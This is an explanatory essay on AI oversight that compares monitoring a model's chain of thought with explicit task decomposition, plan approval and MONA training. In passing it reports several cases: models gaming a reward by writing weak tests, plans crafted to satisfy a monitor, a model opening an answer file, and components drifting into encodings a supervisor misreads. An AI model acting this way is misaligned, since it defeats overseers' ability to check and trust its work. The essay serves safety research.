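| It is faithful | Justification written after the fact | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | A weak monitor | The share of harmful behaviour the monitor misses |
| Reading the trace is more useful than watching actions alone | A trace too poor to help | The difference between monitors with and without the trace |

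The conditions must all hold, so a good result for one doesn't make up for a failure in another. Astra can solve harder problems without writing, which weakens the first condition even if the text it does write is readable. The decline extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind has described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible and informative.

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose and found that no company reported all five measures, though each measure was reported by at least one. They note that the companies are hard to compare because they use different tests and metrics. OpenAI released Astra despite the scrutiny its disclosure attracted, so publishing a decline may not be enough to prevent one.

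All five conditions concern harmful behaviour, so a trace could meet them all even if a model with no harmful aim fails to subtract the multiples of 15.

### Comparing the two approaches

The four checks from the counting problem make the difference clearer.

| Check | Explicit decomposition | Monitoring a learned chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| The subtasks together suffice for the task | A supervisor can review the list before the work begins, but may overlook a gap | A reader has to reconstruct the list afterwards, and the text may give no sign of a missing part |
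| Each subtask result is correct | Each part has its own question and answer, so a checker can test it separately | A reader has to find the steps first, and current monitors often miss false ones |
| The answer comes from the subtask results | The system can guarantee this if the last component receives nothing else | Someone has to alter or resample the trace, which requires access to the model |
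| A reader can follow it | The designer can specify the format, but training may still change what the messages mean | Depends on the model's training, and can get worse from one model to the next |

Explicit decomposition does better on every row of the table, though only the third entry in its column is a guarantee. The table omits an advantage of monitoring. A monitor reading the trace might discover that the model had opened a file of answers, whereas a supervisor who checks three counts and a subtraction would learn only whether those are right. If the components of a decomposition are reasoning models, each one also writes a trace that somebody may need to read.

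The approaches differ most in how they handle implicit influence. A monitor has to detect that a remark affected the answer, which the GPT-5 monitor did in 16% of everyday choices. With explicit decomposition, a designer can keep the remark away from components that don't need it. Experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that this helps, since biasing hints did less damage when the model answered subquestions in separate contexts. But it works only for information a subtask doesn't need. A component that diagnoses thyroid disease may need the patient's sex, and the designer then can't prevent that information from affecting the reasoning in ways that don't appear in the trace.

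### What explicit decomposition costs

The same 2023 experiments compared accuracy directly, using a language model with the same base as Claude 1.3. In the version with separate contexts, the model wrote a list of subquestions, answered the ones that didn't depend on others, and put those answers into the remaining subquestions. It repeated this until it had enough information to answer the original question. The table compares this method with an ordinary chain of thought and with answering immediately after seeing some examples.

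| Questions | Immediate answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Subquestions in separate contexts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 77.0 | 87.3 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA (questions with implied steps) | 79.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 88.0 | 91.0 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 74.7 | 78.7 | 75.3 |

Decomposition clearly beat an immediate answer on the two sets of questions that split naturally into subquestions. For example, a model can answer a HotpotQA question about whether two bands had the same number of members by looking up each band. On the other two sets, decomposition did about as well as an immediate answer, as far as 300 questions per set can show. An ordinary chain of thought did best on all four sets.

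Some of the loss comes from missing context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to revise their examples because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense in isolation. In the counting problem, "How many numbers are in both lists?" is clear to someone who has the lists, but a component that sees only the question can't answer it. Giving the component more context solves this, but that context can then influence its answer again.

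This result comes from a 2023 model that hadn't learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A current model might write better subquestions and lose less accuracy. It might also lose more, because its training has taught it to revise its approach as it goes, which a fixed list of subquestions makes difficult.

Explicit structure can also lose its meaning. Suppose a developer trains two components together and rewards them for the final answer. One is meant to count the multiples of 15, and the other combines the counts. If the first reports 7 and the second learns to subtract one less than the number it receives, the system calculates 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Both components earn the full reward, but a supervisor who reads the 7 as the count would be wrong. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research where language models trained on outcomes drifted away from readable English. Messages between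 components could drift for the same reason, just as "scoreboard" took on a new meaning in o3's traces.

A developer can prevent this by training or checking each component against its own question, so that a report of 7 is wrong regardless of what happens next. This sacrifices some of the performance that end-to-end training would add. Ought accepted this loss when it proposed rejecting changes that make a component's role less clear.

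### Approving the plan and leaving the reasoning free

A developer can require some structure without specifying every step. A model could propose a plan for a person or another model to approve, then reason freely within each part. For the review of iron supplements, the plan might be to clarify the question, search for papers, assess each study and combine the results. A reviewer who noticed that the plan omitted a check for risk of bias could add one before the model read any studies.

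The model would then assess each study in a separate context, without seeing the user's remark about hoping the supplements work. A monitor could read the trace for each part alongside the question it was supposed to answer, and would no longer have to work out where one study's assessment ended and the next began in a single long text.

However, plans can change, as the plan in the invented counting trace did twice, so a useful system would have to let the model submit revised plans. If it submitted twenty revisions, as many times as R1 returned to its competing approaches to seating people around a table, a busy reviewer might start approving them without reading them.

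Training is a separate difficulty. If the reward for the final answer also shapes how the model writes plans, the model could learn to propose whatever makes the later steps easy to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to avoid this in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the rewards that come after it. MONA removes that credit and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be:

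- ordinary training: credit for step t = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T
- MONA: credit for step t = rₜ + aₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward for step t, T is the last step, and aₜ is the overseer's approval. The overseer can look ahead, but the model gains nothing from later results that the overseer didn't anticipate.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, because easy tests made the reward for passing easier to get. With MONA, the reward for passing did not affect how the model learned to write tests, so that reward gave it no incentive to weaken them. Another experiment covered a case like the drifting messages above, in which one step encodes information for the next.

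MONA addresses only strategies that span several steps. A model in training can still mislead the overseer within a single step. If the overseer is a fixed model, the model in training could learn to write plans that merely look good, as happened when Baker and colleagues rewarded a monitor's approval. The overseer must also be able to recognise a good plan.

Steven Byrnes raised this last problem in 2023, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. In the version of process-based supervision he discussed, people judge each piece of an AI system's work before it affects the world, and never revise the judgement based on what happens. He accepted that this could stop training from rewarding manipulation that people fail to notice. But he thought it would make the powerful systems where safety matters most much less capable, and perhaps unable to do anything important. If an unusual step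 would work but the overseer can't see why, training won't reinforce it.

Byrnes based this on his expectations about how powerful AI systems would work, and MONA's small experiments can't settle it. The loss in performance also depends on how large the parts are. A plan whose only item is "review the forty studies" would let the model use everything it learned from end-to-end training, but a supervisor would have to rely on monitoring to check nearly all the work. A plan that asked for separate judgements on each study's population, design and risk of bias would give the supervisor 120 answers to check, but leave the model little room to find a better way to do the review.
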